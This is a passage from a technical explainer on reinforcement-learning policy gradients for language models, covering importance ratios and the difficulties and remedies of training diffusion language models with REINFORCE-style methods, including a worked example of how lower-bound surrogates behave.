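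The statistically correct importance ratio divides the response's probability after x′ by its probability after x, the context in which it was sampled. Using this ratio recovers ordinary training on x′, which cancels the method's intended effect. If the program instead computes both probabilities after x′, the ratios start at 1 and the logs look normal, even though the responses were sampled after x.

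### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked response and fills in some of the positions at each step, in any order. There is no "next token", so the token-level formulation has no obvious action. Treating the whole response as the action is also difficult, because REINFORCE needs the response's log-probability. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that computing it would require a sum over all the paths that lead to the same text. If the model fills one position at a time, a response of 1,000 tokens can be filled in 1,000! orders, or about 10^2568.

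Some methods replace the log-probability with a lower bound that is easier to compute. *SPG* (2025) points out that this is a problem for responses with negative rewards, because training can lower the bound without lowering the probability itself. Suppose the toy model can fill its two positions in either order, each chosen half the time. It produces "ab" with probability 0.30 in one order and 0.28 in the other, so the overall probability is 0.29. The average of the two logarithms, −1.24, is a lower bound just below the true log-probability. If training then changes the two probabilities to 0.56 and 0.02, the bound falls to −2.25, but the model still writes "ab" 29 per cent of the time. Positive rewards don't have this problem, because raising a lower bound raises the guaranteed minimum for the log-probability.

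The other remedy is to redefine the action. In *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the state is the partly masked text, the action is the set of tokens filled in at one step, and the reward comes after the last step. The program can compute the probability of each action exactly, so it doesn't need a bound. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) uses nearly the same MDP, with the next, less masked text as the action, and gives each step its own baseline. The steps in both papers resemble turns, but the model receives no reply between them.

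The model often determines which positions to fill as well as what to put in them, usually by picking those where it is most confident. If the program draws the positions at random from probabilities that depend on the weights, the positions are part of the action, and their log-probability belongs in the loss. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients* includes this term and reports that it greatly improves performance. If the program always takes the most confident positions, the loss has no such term. Training can still change the order indirectly, as the stepwise-advantage paper notes, because making a token more probable also makes its position more likely to be filled first.
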